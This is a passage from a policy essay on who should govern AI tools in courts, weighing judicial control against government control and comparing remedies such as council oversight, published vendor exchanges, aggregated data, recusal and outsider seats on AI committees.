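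The group would keep the ban on profiling. It would also let companies and researchers obtain fuller versions of decisions, for a fee, under agreements with the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. That would make it harder to target judges, but the judiciary would control access to the data needed to study it. The group's 12 members were judges, prosecutors, court staff, officials and law professors. It had no practising lawyers as members, though some were among the more than 60 people it heard.

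### Whether judges should control AI in courts

Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use. Governments may pass general laws on AI, but in her view judiciaries must govern their own use. Her main reason is that a government or company that controls the tools can influence judgments without giving anyone an order. She also says the right to an independent tribunal requires a human judge. She expects judges to consult technologists, lawyers and the public, to test tools before adopting them, and to publish key information so that people can challenge the systems in court. She welcomes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compares judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who don't. Such research can bring in outside expertise under judges' supervision.

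Satterthwaite's recommendations aren't binding. They were informed by consultations with judges, bar associations and people who build legal tools for the public. The International Association of Judges reports in *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* (2025) that its members took part that April and May. Her case against government control is strong, especially in countries where politicians already attack the courts, but it is weaker on what should happen when judges choose bad tools. A judiciary that controls its own tools may be as reluctant as any other buyer to admit that it chose badly.

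Control by judges also makes conflicts of role more common. Judges have long applied procedural rules written by other judges, and helping to draft a rule is usually a poor reason to remove a judge from a case. The judge might apply what the drafting committee meant instead of what it wrote, but an appeal court can correct that. The conflict is much more serious if a litigant argues that the rule is unlawful, or that a tool the judge chose made the hearing unfair. The judge should then step aside, because they would be assessing their own work.

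Recusal works only if another judge can hear the case. If a supreme court's judges have jointly approved a drafting tool for the whole country, they all have a conflict of interest when someone challenges its use. A small committee could approve tools instead, so that most judges could still hear a challenge.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by a judicial council | Keeps case files and override logs away from the government | Senior judges may use the logs against junior ones |
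| Published exchanges | Let outsiders see who asked for a change | Must leave out confidential files and security flaws |
| Aggregated data | Make it harder to single out a judge | Can still identify judges in small courts, and can hide rare faults |
| Recusal | Gives litigants a judge who didn't choose the tool | Fails if every available judge approved it |
| Seats for defenders and the public | Bring in people who see the harm from mistakes | One member can lose every vote |

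Even a body inside the judicial system can threaten judges' independence, which matters because a judicial council like Brazil's is the most obvious place to supervise courts' AI. In May 2023 the inspectorate attached to Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council asked a court to lift banking secrecy for several judges, prosecutors and investigators and their families, according to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 132*. The inspectors had stayed in office after their terms expired, and in April 2025 the CJEU held that this was inconsistent with judicial independence, as BTA's *EU Court Holds that Post-Term Operation of Supreme Judicial Council's Inspectorate Infringes* (2025) reports. Verfassungsblog's *Hot Rule of Law Potatoes* (2025) describes continuing concern that political interests have captured the inspectorate. A body that held every judge's override log would have similar power,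 so its members should serve fixed terms and have no say over judges' careers.

Publishing exchanges is probably the cheapest remedy and the one that most limits vendors' influence. If a vendor asks a court to stop recording a certain type of error, the request should be as public as a comment on Rule 707. The court can withhold details of a security flaw until the vendor fixes it, and can describe a faulty draft without naming the parties or the judge. England's new steering group could publish the concerns it receives in the same way.

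A court can make aggregated data safer by combining figures from several courthouses and publishing yearly totals instead of monthly ones. But a yearly total would conceal a fault that affected six judgments in one winter. The council therefore needs the detailed records even if the public gets only totals, and someone outside the judiciary has to be able to question what the council does with them.

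Defenders and members of the public could sit on the council's AI committee. On the American evidence committee, the one federal public defender could describe what defenders were already seeing. A lone member can't make the others act, so the AI committee could let any two members order an audit of a tool and require the committee to publish its reasons if it rejects the auditor's advice. Neither power would let an outsider see a judge's deliberations or change a ruling.
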